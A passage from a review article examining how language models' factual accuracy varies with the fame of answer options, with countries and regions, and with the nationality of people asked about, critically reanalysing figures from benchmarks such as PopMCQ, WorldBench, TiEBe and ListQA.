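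*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* argues that the options can influence a model's choice more than the question does, and proposes a score based on how far the probabilities shift when the question is added. PopMCQ has no version without the question. Adding one would show directly whether models prefer famous names when they see only the options.

The researchers also tested several stronger models on MuSiQue. Here are two of them, both from 2025, alongside four open models:

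| Model | S1 | S2 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.1 | 47.4 | 49.0 |
| Phi-4 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

The open models' accuracy stays about the same or rises when the wrong options become famous. Claude's falls by 6.4 points and Gemini's by 7.4, and both score highest in S5. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini also falls, from 70.1% to 64.5%. With 874 questions, a difference of six or seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. One untested explanation is that famous wrong options are easier to eliminate, and weak models gain as much from this as they lose by choosing famous names. Strong models would gain less because they already reject options that don't fit.

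But some of the figures for the stronger models can't be right. Claude's high-popularity selection rate in S2 is given as 50.5%, but its error rate was only 41.3%. The two most popular options in S2 are both wrong, so the selection rate can't exceed the error rate. Gemini's figures have the same problem, at 52.1% and 44.6%. Ties can't explain this, since even counting all three wrong options would only make the two rates equal. The mistake may affect only the selection rates and leave the accuracies intact. Even so, the drop for Claude and Gemini is the most direct evidence in the paper that famous options mislead models, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of that drop.

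### Questions a model can answer without options

A model may choose a famous wrong option because it doesn't know the answer. To rule this out, Abdallah and colleagues had five models answer the MuSiQue questions with no options shown, then measured S2 accuracy on the questions each model had answered correctly.

| Model | Correct without options | S2, all questions | S2, questions answered correctly without options |
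|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 45.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8 | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-4 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5 | 31.1 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.2 | 33.6 | 33.5 |

Models had just answered these known questions correctly, yet their combined accuracy was only 52%, even though the right answer was among the options. The paper attributes the errors to the famous options, but it gives no S1 or S5 accuracy on the same questions as a control. If accuracy was also about 52% on S1 and S5, fame would not explain the errors.

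Gemma 2 9B's errors seem to come from the question format instead, which required it to choose a letter without any examples to follow. It got only 29.3% right in S1, where the wrong options were random, and it did no better on questions it could answer than on the rest.

The paper also reports that 99.8% of the wrong answers chosen on known questions were more popular than the right answer. In S2 every wrong option is more popular than the right answer, so the figure would be about 100% for any model, including one that picks letters at random.

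A comparison across versions has a similar weakness. When the 22 models answered a question wrong in S2, they answered it correctly in S5 29% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the S2 errors can't be explained by lack of knowledge. But a model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of picking the right answer in S5. The rate was 27% in S1, where the wrong options were chosen at random, so making them obscure helped only slightly more.

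On EntityQuestions, the models went from wrong in S1 to right in S2, where the wrong options were famous, more often than from right to wrong. They were right in S1 but wrong in S2 on 13.3% of the questions. Since they got 44.9% right in S1, they were right in both versions on 44.9 − 13.3 = 31.6%. Their accuracy in S2 was 51.0%, so they were right only in S2 on 51.0 − 31.6 = 19.4%.

### "None of the above"

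S6 replaces the right answer with "None of the above". The open models chose this option an average of 14.5% of the time across the four question sets, well below the 25% expected from guessing. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.2 1B and Falcon 7B never chose it, and Qwen2.5 7B chose it 3.2% of the time.

Abdallah and colleagues attribute this to a preference for popular names. In their summary of S6, models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the most popular option 34% of the time. That leaves 55% for the two obscure options, averaging 27.5% each. If the models had ignored fame, each of the three named options would have received a third of the remaining 89%, or about 30%. The famous option therefore got only about four points more than an equal share, even though the researchers made the difference in fame as large as they could.

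Some models favored the famous option more strongly. Qwen2.5 7B had a popularity gap of 0.476 on MuSiQue. "None of the above" counts as having no popularity, and the two obscure options probably had very little, so the model must have chosen the famous one in nearly half the questions, compared with about a third if the shares had been equal.

However, models fail mostly because they tend not to reject all the named options, whether famous or obscure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest a reason in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. If a model looks for the option that seems least wrong instead of one that is clearly right, it will usually choose a named option.

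A high score in S6 is also hard to interpret, because a model that always chose "None of the above" would get every question right. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it on 68.6% of the MuSiQue questions, though it had answered only 31.2% correctly in S1. It may just favour that phrase. Testing this would require offering "None of the above" in questions where one of the names is correct.

### How PopDebias changes an answer

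Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction called PopDebias, which changes the probabilities a model gives to the four options without any further training of the model. It assumes that each probability p is proportional to the product of two parts:

p ∝ π × φ

Here π is a popularity prior, which is larger for more famous options, and φ is the probability the model would assign to an option if fame had no influence. Dividing p by π would recover φ. Neither is observable, so PopDebias estimates the strength of the prior and lowers the probabilities of famous options accordingly.

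It first estimates a bias strength, b, for the question, using a small statistical model with five inputs: the language model's confidence, the popularity of its choice, the rank of that choice among the four, the highest popularity among the options and the variance of their popularities. The researchers fit the statistical model on about 10% of the questions, for which they know the right answers, to predict how much more popular the language model's choice is than the right answer.

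PopDebias then multiplies each probability by a weight, w = 1 − b × popularity, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight stands in for division by π and avoids the extreme values that division could produce. In the following invented example, the question asks who wrote the music for a forgotten western, and b is 0.6:

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | After weighting | Final |
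|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ennio Morricone | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| A well-known composer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| A minor composer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.131 | 0.137 |
| The actual composer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.376 | 0.370 |

The product is 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.180 for Morricone and 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.235 for the actual composer. Dividing each by the sum of all four products, 0.625, gives 0.288 and 0.376, so the answer changes from Morricone to the actual composer.

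The last step, tempering, lowers the model's confidence by bringing the probabilities closer together. It multiplies each weighted probability by γ = 1 − b × c × ψ and divides the remaining probability equally among the options. Here c is the original confidence, and ψ measures how unevenly popularity is distributed among the options (0 if all are equally popular, 1 if one has all of it). In the example ψ is 0.18, so γ = 1 − 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.18 ≈ 0.95, and the remaining 5% is divided equally among the four options. Tempering doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so all the changes in accuracy come from the weights.

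PopDebias uses the content of the question only through the model's original probabilities. If Morricone had written the music, the same adjustment would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Whether the method helps therefore depends on how often the right answer is less famous than the model's choice.

### Where the gains come from

PopDebias improved average accuracy in every version:

| Version | Popularity of the right answer | Before | After |
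|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Usually low | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| S2 | Always the lowest | 43.8 | 75.8 |
| S3 | The lowest, except in substituted questions | 42.4 | 64.5 |
| S4 | Usually low | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| S5 | The highest, except in substituted questions | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| S6 | Zero | 14.5 | 25.9 |

The largest gain was 54.1 points, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue in S2, where accuracy rose from 31.1% to 85.2%. Gains like this probably come mostly from the design of S2, because always choosing the least popular option would get every S2 question right without any language model.

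The inputs to PopDebias can also reveal when a model is wrong. In S2, the model's choice is right if it is the least popular option and wrong otherwise. A correction fitted on S2 questions can learn to make no change when the model picks the least popular option and to penalise fame heavily otherwise. The S6 gain arises similarly, because "None of the above" has a popularity of zero and so always keeps its full weight.

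The gain of about 7 points in S1 is more relevant to ordinary tests, where the wrong options aren't chosen for their fame. But PopMCQ contains only questions with at least three wrong candidates more popular than the right answer, so the right answer tends to be relatively obscure in S1 too. A fairer test would use ordinary exam questions, including those with famous answers.

Abdallah and colleagues cite the small S5 gain as evidence that PopDebias does no harm when the right answer is the famous one. But on true S5 questions, the right answer is the most popular option, so PopDebias gives it the lowest weight. The correction can therefore never turn a wrong answer into a right one, and accuracy on these questions can only stay the same or fall. The whole gain must come from the S1 questions that the researchers substituted.

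PopDebias also improved calibration. For Llama 3 8B on EntityQuestions in S2, expected calibration error fell from 0.194 to 0.064. The model's average confidence barely changed (from 0.836 to 0.828), while its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. The improvement in calibration therefore comes mainly from the higher accuracy, and both gains would disappear on questions where fame doesn't reveal the answer.

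Other methods had little effect on S2 accuracy. When Abdallah and colleagues warned four models that popular options may be wrong, accuracy on MuSiQue changed by between −4.2 and +2.8 points. Asking the models to think step by step changed it by between −4.3 and +3.8 points. They also tried PriDe, a method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that corrects a model's preference for particular letters, such as A. It changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, which is unsurprising because the options were in random order. None of these methods used popularity scores, which are enough to identify the right answer in S2, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

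PopDebias needs the probability of each option, which most commercial models don't provide. It also needs a list of options whose popularity it can look up. An open question has no such list, so someone would first have to generate candidate answers, and the right one might not be among them.

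## Questions about different countries and regions

A fair comparison of countries requires asking the same questions about each one. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 language models for the same 11 statistics about nearly every country. They took the correct answers from the World Bank, which publishes yearly figures on subjects such as population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of women in parliament. Each statistic covers about 200 countries, so each model was asked 2,225 questions. The models all date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Gemini and small open models such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

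### How WorldBench measures error

Each prompt contains an instruction to reply only with a number, a worked example about Switzerland, and then the question. A program extracts the number from the reply, allowing for words such as "million". It found a number in 89% of replies, and in a sample checked by hand it read 98.7% of the numbers correctly. Refusals and unreadable replies don't count towards the score. The correct answer is the average of the official figures available for 2020 to 2022.

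The error of a reply is

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's number and b is the official one. A perfect answer scores 0, and the worst possible answer scores 1. Doubling the true figure and halving it both give 0.5.

Suppose unemployment is 20% in one country and 2% in another, and a model overestimates both by two percentage points. The error is |22 − 20| / 22 = 0.09 for the first country and |4 − 2| / 4 = 0.5 for the second. The second error is more than five times as large, although the model missed by the same number of points.

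Averaged over all models and statistics, the error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Moayeri and colleagues also divided the countries into random groups, and for nearly every model the differences in error between those groups were much smaller than the differences between regions and income groups.

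The models had probably seen the figures for poor countries too, since the World Bank publishes them all online. The 650 replies that cited the World Bank as their source still had an average error of 0.465. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text about each country matters, which would fit the evidence that a model needs to see a fact many times to recall it reliably.

### Other explanations for the gap

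Small values inflate this kind of error, as the unemployment example shows, but the countries with small values aren't always the poor ones. Emissions per person are tiny in most low-income countries, and emissions are among the statistics with the largest gaps. Maternal deaths, however, are rare in rich countries, so the same effect raises the errors there. Some statistics are also easier to guess for one group. For example, a model can do well on access to electricity in rich countries by always answering 100%.

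Official figures also change over time. The figure for a single year from 2018 to 2022 differed from the three-year average by 5.6% on average, from less than 1% for agricultural land to about 10% for women in parliament. A model that had learned slightly old figures would lose some accuracy, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 13 points between income groups. When the researchers specified the year 2021 in the question, the gap hardly changed (0.133, compared with 0.141 for the same models when no year was given). They don't say whether the figures for poorer countries change more than the rest.

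Poorer countries often have weaker statistics, with infrequent censuses and more reliance on estimates. Different organisations may publish different numbers, so a model that repeats a United Nations estimate scores lower if its answer is checked against a different World Bank figure. When a model from the company Cohere could search the web, its gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, which suggests that these differences aren't the main cause of the gap. If the official figures for poor countries were much harder to match, a larger gap should have remained.

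The example in the prompt seems to matter more. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the 15 open models with Colombia or Mali in place of Switzerland:

| Income group | Error with Switzerland | Error with Colombia | Error with Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.382 | 0.388 | 0.412 |
| Upper middle | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.437 |
| Lower middle | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.458 |
| Low | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.479 |

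When the example in the prompt used Mali instead of Switzerland, the gap between high-income and low-income countries fell by more than half, from 0.155 to 0.067, though the researchers describe it as slightly smaller. The gap in median errors, which outliers affect less, also halved. A model that can't recall a figure may produce one close to the example, and Swiss figures are far from those for Chad. Much of the income gap in these models may therefore come from the prompt. The remaining gap still favours rich countries, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on commercial models such as GPT-4.

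### News events

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested knowledge of events instead of statistics. They started from Wikipedia pages that list notable events by year, covering 22 countries and a worldwide category from 2015 to April 2025. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 17,370 English questions from the news reports and other sources cited on those pages. It also translated 6,076 of them into the local language, for a total of 23,446. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the answers and agreed with a human on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

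The nine models included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025. Accuracy for 12 of the 22 countries was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Some of the events happened after a model's training had ended. Leaving out everything from 2023 onwards reduced the number of countries with gaps of at least 20 points to nine, and the largest gap to 40 points. Even GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, had large regional gaps.

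The figures for some countries are very uncertain. Only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo concern events before 2023, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The events may also differ in prominence between countries. The United Kingdom has 4,242 questions, which probably include many minor events that a shorter list would omit. This would lower the British score and make the gap between Britain and less documented countries look smaller than it is.

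Almeida and colleagues also compared accuracy on events before 2023 with social and economic indicators. For questions in English, the Spearman correlation was 0.73 with gross domestic product (GDP), 0.55 with the Human Development Index (which combines income, education and life expectancy) and 0.15 with population. They conclude that models recall more about wealthier countries. But GDP measures the size of a whole economy, so India ranks far above New Zealand. The weaker correlation with human development is better evidence about living standards. The abstract gives a correlation of more than 0.7 with human development, but that is a Pearson correlation (which measures how closely points follow a straight line) for questions in local languages. The Pearson correlation for questions in English is 0.52.

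WorldBench suggests the opposite, since models' errors were more strongly correlated with economic output per worker (−0.40) than with total GDP (−0.19). However, Moayeri and colleagues seem to have calculated these Pearson correlations on raw values, so a few huge economies may distort the figure for total GDP. The two studies don't settle whether models know more about rich countries or about countries with large economies.

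Asking questions in the local language changed accuracy by less than 3 points for 10 of the 16 countries tested. Accuracy fell sharply for Ethiopia in Amharic and for Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin.

### Lists of facts in 2026 models

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) provides the most recent regional results. It tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 9,045 questions. Each question asks for a list of at least three items, such as the films that won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The F1 score combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of all the correct items that the model listed. Among models answering without thinking, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%.

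In every model family and at every size, the models did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, which would be surprising if models simply knew more about rich countries. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that all their questions are in English, while facts about other regions are often documented mainly in local languages. That doesn't explain the South American scores either, because most of those questions are about Brazil, where people mainly speak Portuguese.

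The choice of questions may explain this result. About 78% of them (7,049) are about the United States, whereas 180 are about South America, including 120 about Brazil. The question writers may have covered only well-known Brazilian topics but included more obscure American ones. The African result also depends mainly on South Africa and Egypt, which account for 240 of the 285 questions. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about most of either continent.

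Leading models in 2026 still had a regional gap, but these studies can't show whether it is closing. WorldBench, TiEBe and ListQA use different questions and scores, so the sizes of their gaps aren't comparable. Running WorldBench on current models, preferably with more than one example country, would give a much clearer answer.

### Counties in the United States

A model can score high on questions about the United States and still know some parts of the country less well. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) has 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. Some have numerical answers, such as median household income, and others are about local events or government.

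Of the 11 models without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 52.5% on the non-numerical questions and 12.8% on the numerical ones. A numerical answer must be within 2% of the official figure, so many guesses that earn partial credit in WorldBench would be marked wrong here.

The sample includes urban, suburban and rural counties, but the main results combine them, so they don't show whether models do worse on rural counties than on urban ones. They do show that models struggle with local facts even in a very well-documented country. Gao and colleagues overstate the benefit of web search. They say it improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but this figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself improved by only 4.3 points.

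### Legal questions in three cities

The right answer to a legal question may depend on the state or city. For *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues rewrote 100 Reddit requests for legal advice as short scenarios that could happen anywhere. The scenarios covered housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers then asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) about each scenario as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

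The model had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They recorded a major error if the summary was wrong in essential respects, and a minor error if, for example, the citation was one subsection off.

| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
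| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The differences between cities are statistically significant, but they concern the cited law and not the advice, which can be right even when the citation is wrong. For example, one model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Only 0.5% of replies cited a law that didn't exist. In the other incorrect citations, the law was real but the section didn't exist or the summary was false, which a user could easily miss.

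Curran and colleagues suggest that models were trained on less text about the law of smaller jurisdictions. The results for Sydney give some support to this. The models cited Australia's national employment law 33 times and made errors 39% of the time. They cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and made an error every time. But the difference may also be due to the subjects of the two laws, since housing had the highest error rate across the three cities.

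Population can't fully explain the results, because English law covers more people than Californian law but the models did worse on London. How a place organises its laws may also matter. Replies about Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, many of them large Californian codes, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A model may learn a few frequently mentioned codes more easily than many separate acts. The scenarios also came from a largely American forum, and removing American terms may not have made them equally typical of all three cities.

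Inconsistency was the best warning sign of an error. The researchers asked each question ten times and evaluated the most common reply. The more often a model repeated that reply word for word, the lower the error rate, with a Spearman correlation of −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones. These correlations use average error rates for each number of repetitions, so they overstate how well repetition identifies a single wrong answer. The relationship was weaker for GPT-4o (−0.60 for all errors).

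### Factual errors and prejudice

A model can be wrong about a country's laws or statistics without being prejudiced against its people. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) studied both problems. They asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9, given each place's coordinates, address and surroundings.

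On six topics where the ratings had a correct answer, including infant mortality, population density and rainfall, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 with the real data. The models made some systematic errors, such as underestimating population density in Africa and India, but Manvi and colleagues describe these as not severe.

The researchers also asked the models to rate how likeable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents were, questions that have no correct answer. The models tended to give lower ratings to people in poorer places. For Gemini Pro, the correlation between these ratings and infant survival was between 0.50 and 0.67. For GPT-4 Turbo, it ranged from 0.10 for morality to 0.47 for work ethic. Although a correlation with infant survival is a sign of knowledge when a model is asked about infant mortality, it is a sign of prejudice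 in ratings of morality.

To compare models, the researchers calculated a bias score:

bias = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. A model can therefore score low by refusing to answer or by rating every place nearly the same. The average score was 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.54 for Gemini Pro. Better data about a country could correct a factual error, but no data would justify rating its residents' morality.

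### The language of the question

A model might answer questions about a Polish writer better in Polish if most of its training text about that writer is in Polish. In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 12 open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They chose 231 people for each of nine languages, based on the languages Wikidata lists for each person, and matched the groups on Wikidata sitelinks. They then asked in all nine languages about each person's date of birth, place of birth, citizenship and occupation.

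Asking about a person in their own language didn't reliably help. Italian worked best for places of birth, even for people with no link to Italy, while English and German worked best for citizenship. Arabic worked worst, even for questions about Arabic speakers. The next table shows how much of the variation in average scores came from the question's language and how much from the person's.

| Fact | Language of the question | Language of the person |
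|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 28% | 45% |
| Place of birth | 63% | 27% |
| Citizenship | 42% | 51% |
| Occupation | 91% | 6% |

The language of the question is the dominant factor for only two of the four facts, although Iferroudjene and colleagues call it the dominant factor overall. The models got only 1% of the dates of birth exactly right, so the figures for that fact mean little.

Arabic speakers had the lowest scores despite the matching on sitelinks. This may be partly because their countries are harder to guess. Naming the wrong city in the right country earns 0.8 points, and Arabic speakers come from many countries, whereas most Hindi speakers come from India. Guessing doesn't explain the low scores for occupation, though, so the models may also have less information about the Arabic speakers.

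Everyone in the study has an article in at least nine language editions of Wikipedia. The results therefore don't cover people known only in their own country, for whom the local language seems most likely to help.

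## Questions about people of different nationalities, with fame held equal

A model that knows less about Paraguayan novelists than about Norwegian ones may simply know less about obscure novelists. In this invented example, a model answers one question about each of 100 novelists from each country:

| Level of fame | Norwegian novelists | Paraguayan novelists |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 of 50 right (80%) | 8 of 10 right (80%) |
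| Medium | 15 of 30 right (50%) | 15 of 30 right (50%) |
| Low | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 12 of 60 right (20%) |
| All | 59% | 35% |

The overall gap is 24 points, but there is none between people who are equally famous. If half the Paraguayans were famous and only a fifth obscure, as among the Norwegians, the model would answer 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 59% of the questions about them correctly too. Nationality has an effect of its own only if some gap remains after this kind of adjustment. Few studies have measured both the fame and the nationality of the people in their questions, so most of the evidence is indirect.

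### Question sets that mostly ask about Americans

In 2021, Gor and colleagues looked for a nationality gap in four standard question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and a set from quiz bowl, a university quiz competition. They used software to find the people mentioned in each question and took their gender, nationality and profession from Wikidata. In Natural Questions, 59% of the questions about people involved an American. TriviaQA was the only set in which Americans were not the most common nationality, with Britons in 41% of the questions about people and Americans in 31%.

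The researchers found no significant relationship between nationality and accuracy in any of the four sets. They used a chi-squared test, which compares the right and wrong answers in each group with the numbers expected if every group did equally well. The quiz bowl system got 56% of the questions about Dutch people right and 88% of those about Irish people, but these percentages could come from as few as 18 and 16 questions. With 18 questions and a true accuracy of 66%, the average for people in that set, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a large gap.

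Gender made a significant difference only in Natural Questions, where accuracy was 82% for women, 71% for men and 24% for questions involving both. Profession mattered in three of the datasets. The published version, *Toward Deconfounding the Effect of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021), adds ambiguity as another source of variation. Questions in Natural Questions that have several accepted answers are often ambiguous. For example, if a question asks who says a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, both Juliet and Shakespeare count as correct. Each doubling of the number of accepted answers cut the odds of a right answer by about 85%.

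That last figure comes from a regression, which estimates the effects of several features at once. One feature was whether the people in a question appeared more than twice in the set's training questions. In quiz bowl, this multiplied the odds of a right answer by nearly seven, which is a kind of popularity effect. But Gor and colleagues included only the characteristics that had passed the chi-squared test, so they never estimated the effect of nationality among equally familiar people, and differences in fame could have hidden a nationality gap.

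The systems they tested also differ greatly from today's models. All four used BERT, an early language model, to find answers in supplied or retrieved text, so the results are weak evidence of what a model can recall from memory. Gor and colleagues warn that the lack of diversity in the questions could itself hide a bias. For example, accuracy on questions about women in Natural Questions was high partly because so many of the women were entertainers, so it is a poor guide to how the system would do on questions about women scientists.

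Popular question sets were still unbalanced four years later. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 benchmarks and looked up the people, places and events in 20 of the datasets. The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, and 31% in StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Britain came second in both, with 9% and 15%, and no other country had more than 4%.

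Of the 29 papers that used human annotators, 17 gave no information about who they were. Four reported where the annotators came from or were hired, which was always the United States, Canada or North America. Kraft and colleagues point out that only one paper, on the WinoGrande benchmark, reported any measures to address social representation. They couldn't test whether the annotators' backgrounds caused the imbalance, because so few papers described those backgrounds.

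Having fewer questions about some countries than others makes differences in accuracy hard to measure, though it doesn't show that accuracy differs. When accuracy is near 50%, a tester needs about 390 questions on each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. If only 2% of a benchmark's questions concern a country, the benchmark would need almost 20,000 questions to include 390 about that country. Comparing people within levels of fame would require even more.

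### Which names replace the right one

Nationality could also affect which wrong answers a model gives. For example, a model that can't recall a Japanese name might tend to give an English one. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu looked for this using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, 1,041 of which have a person's name as the answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 33.6% of those 1,041 right, compared with 38% to 40% on the whole set. They also tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it declined to answer about 60% of the questions.

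A classifier sorted the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong names into 12 groups by origin. Accuracy varied substantially between the groups, but English names, the largest group, didn't have the highest accuracy. The wrong names were distributed across the groups much like the correct ones. If GPT-4o generally defaulted to English names, they should have made up a clearly larger share of the wrong names than of the correct ones. Substitutions in opposite directions could still cancel out in these totals, so the model may confuse particular groups without favouring English overall.

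Mistakes by the classifier could also hide a small shift. It assigns about 80% of Wikipedia names to the correct group out of 12, and its training labels record where academics work, which may not be where they come from. GPT-4o checked a sample of the names and judged about 95% of those given East Asian countries to be plausible, but only about 60% of those given African countries.

Names are a poor guide to nationality, even when their origins are classified correctly. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (2024) points out that many Americans, Canadians and Australians have European surnames because of past immigration. Looking people up can also cause problems. The same paper found that a Wikipedia dataset listed the Brazilian hurdler Jailma de Lima and the Cuban cyclist Dania Pérez as American. Gor and colleagues, who used Wikidata, counted citizens of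 the Soviet Union as Russian and citizens of the Holy Roman Empire as Italian.

The main limitation of the SimpleQA analysis is that it didn't control for fame. The groups with the lowest accuracy may be those with questions about the most obscure people. The result is evidence against a general preference for English names in GPT-4o, but it can't show whether the model knows less about people of some nationalities than about equally famous people of others.

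### Leaders who held the same office

Choosing people with the same job makes people from different countries more comparable. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 write biographies, in nine languages, of the people who led each country in 2015. They scored the biographies with a method adapted from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Software splits each biography into statements of one fact each, checks them against the person's English Wikipedia article, and calculates the percentage that the article supports.

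| Language of the biography | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| French | 59.5 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| Swahili | 64.3 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Arabic | 49.3 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Average of all nine languages | 56.6 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 57.6 |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is biased towards the West because leaders from the Americas scored highest in six of the nine languages, but the differences are small. In English, individual scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. With 35 countries in the Americas and 54 in Africa, the 2.5-point gap between the two regions has a standard error of about 1.9, so it may be due to chance. Scores varied much more with the language of the biography than with the leader's continent, averaging 63% in Spanish and 49% in Korean and Chinese.

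The scoring could also produce a gap where none exists. A true statement counts as unsupported if the English article leaves it out, which is more likely when the article is short. The researchers saw this when they tried other language editions of Wikipedia as the reference, where shorter articles gave less accurate scores. The score also measures only precision, not how much the model wrote.

People who hold the same office can differ greatly in fame. The leaders of 2015, for example, include both Barack Obama and the president of Palau. Fame can affect these scores far more than the leader's continent did here. When Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a broader range of people, it scored 80% on those mentioned most often and 16% on those mentioned least often. The small differences between continents may mean that even minor heads of state are well documented, in which case the result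 wouldn't apply to poets or footballers.

Min and colleagues chose their 183 people evenly from combinations of nationality and frequency, which is a better design for separating the two. *Core* (2024) describes a larger dataset of the same kind, with 64 entries for each of 16 combinations of frequency and region, or 1,024 in total. Both measure frequency rather oddly, as the larger of a mention count and a page-view count, even though these are in different units. Still, comparing regions within each level of frequency would be an easy first test for a nationality gap.

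### Rival inventors and prominent countries

Researchers can also adjust for the amount of text about a person. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines inventions and discoveries with rival national claimants, such as the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov. The odds that a model named a claimant were 1.59 times as high when the question was in that person's national language, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%.

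The researchers then adjusted for the size of the claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. The odds ratio fell only to 1.50, so article size explains little of the advantage. This evidence is weakened by the fact that article size is a crude measure of how much text about someone a model was trained on, and its Spearman correlation with how often models named the claimant was just 0.20. The researchers expect the largest differences to lie in local material that Wikipedia doesn't reflect. They found article sizes for 42 claimants in 12 languages, which makes 504 combinations, but they report 588, the number for all 49 claimants.

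In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the same 100 questions about official statistics for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, average accuracy was 50% for the United States, 49% for Britain and 20% for Nigeria. They argue that online prominence can't explain the low Nigerian score, because the models did about equally well on the United States and Britain even though the United States is far more prominent.

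That conclusion doesn't follow, because extra mentions may help a lot up to some level and very little beyond it, and British and American statistics may both be above that level. The 100 questions also cover fewer independent facts than it appears, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. A model that hadn't learned that report would miss most of them.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model on all 54 African countries. It answered 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The low statistics score is more likely due to a shortage of text repeating these particular figures than to a general weakness in recalling facts about Africa, which should have lowered the other two scores as well.

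### Matching equally famous authors

Berman and colleagues made the most careful comparison of equally famous people, though for race and gender instead of nationality. In their benchmark, ATTRIBENCH, models must name who wrote a quotation. The benchmark draws on a collection of 500,000 quotations, in which the White men quoted typically had about three times as many Google hits as the Black women.

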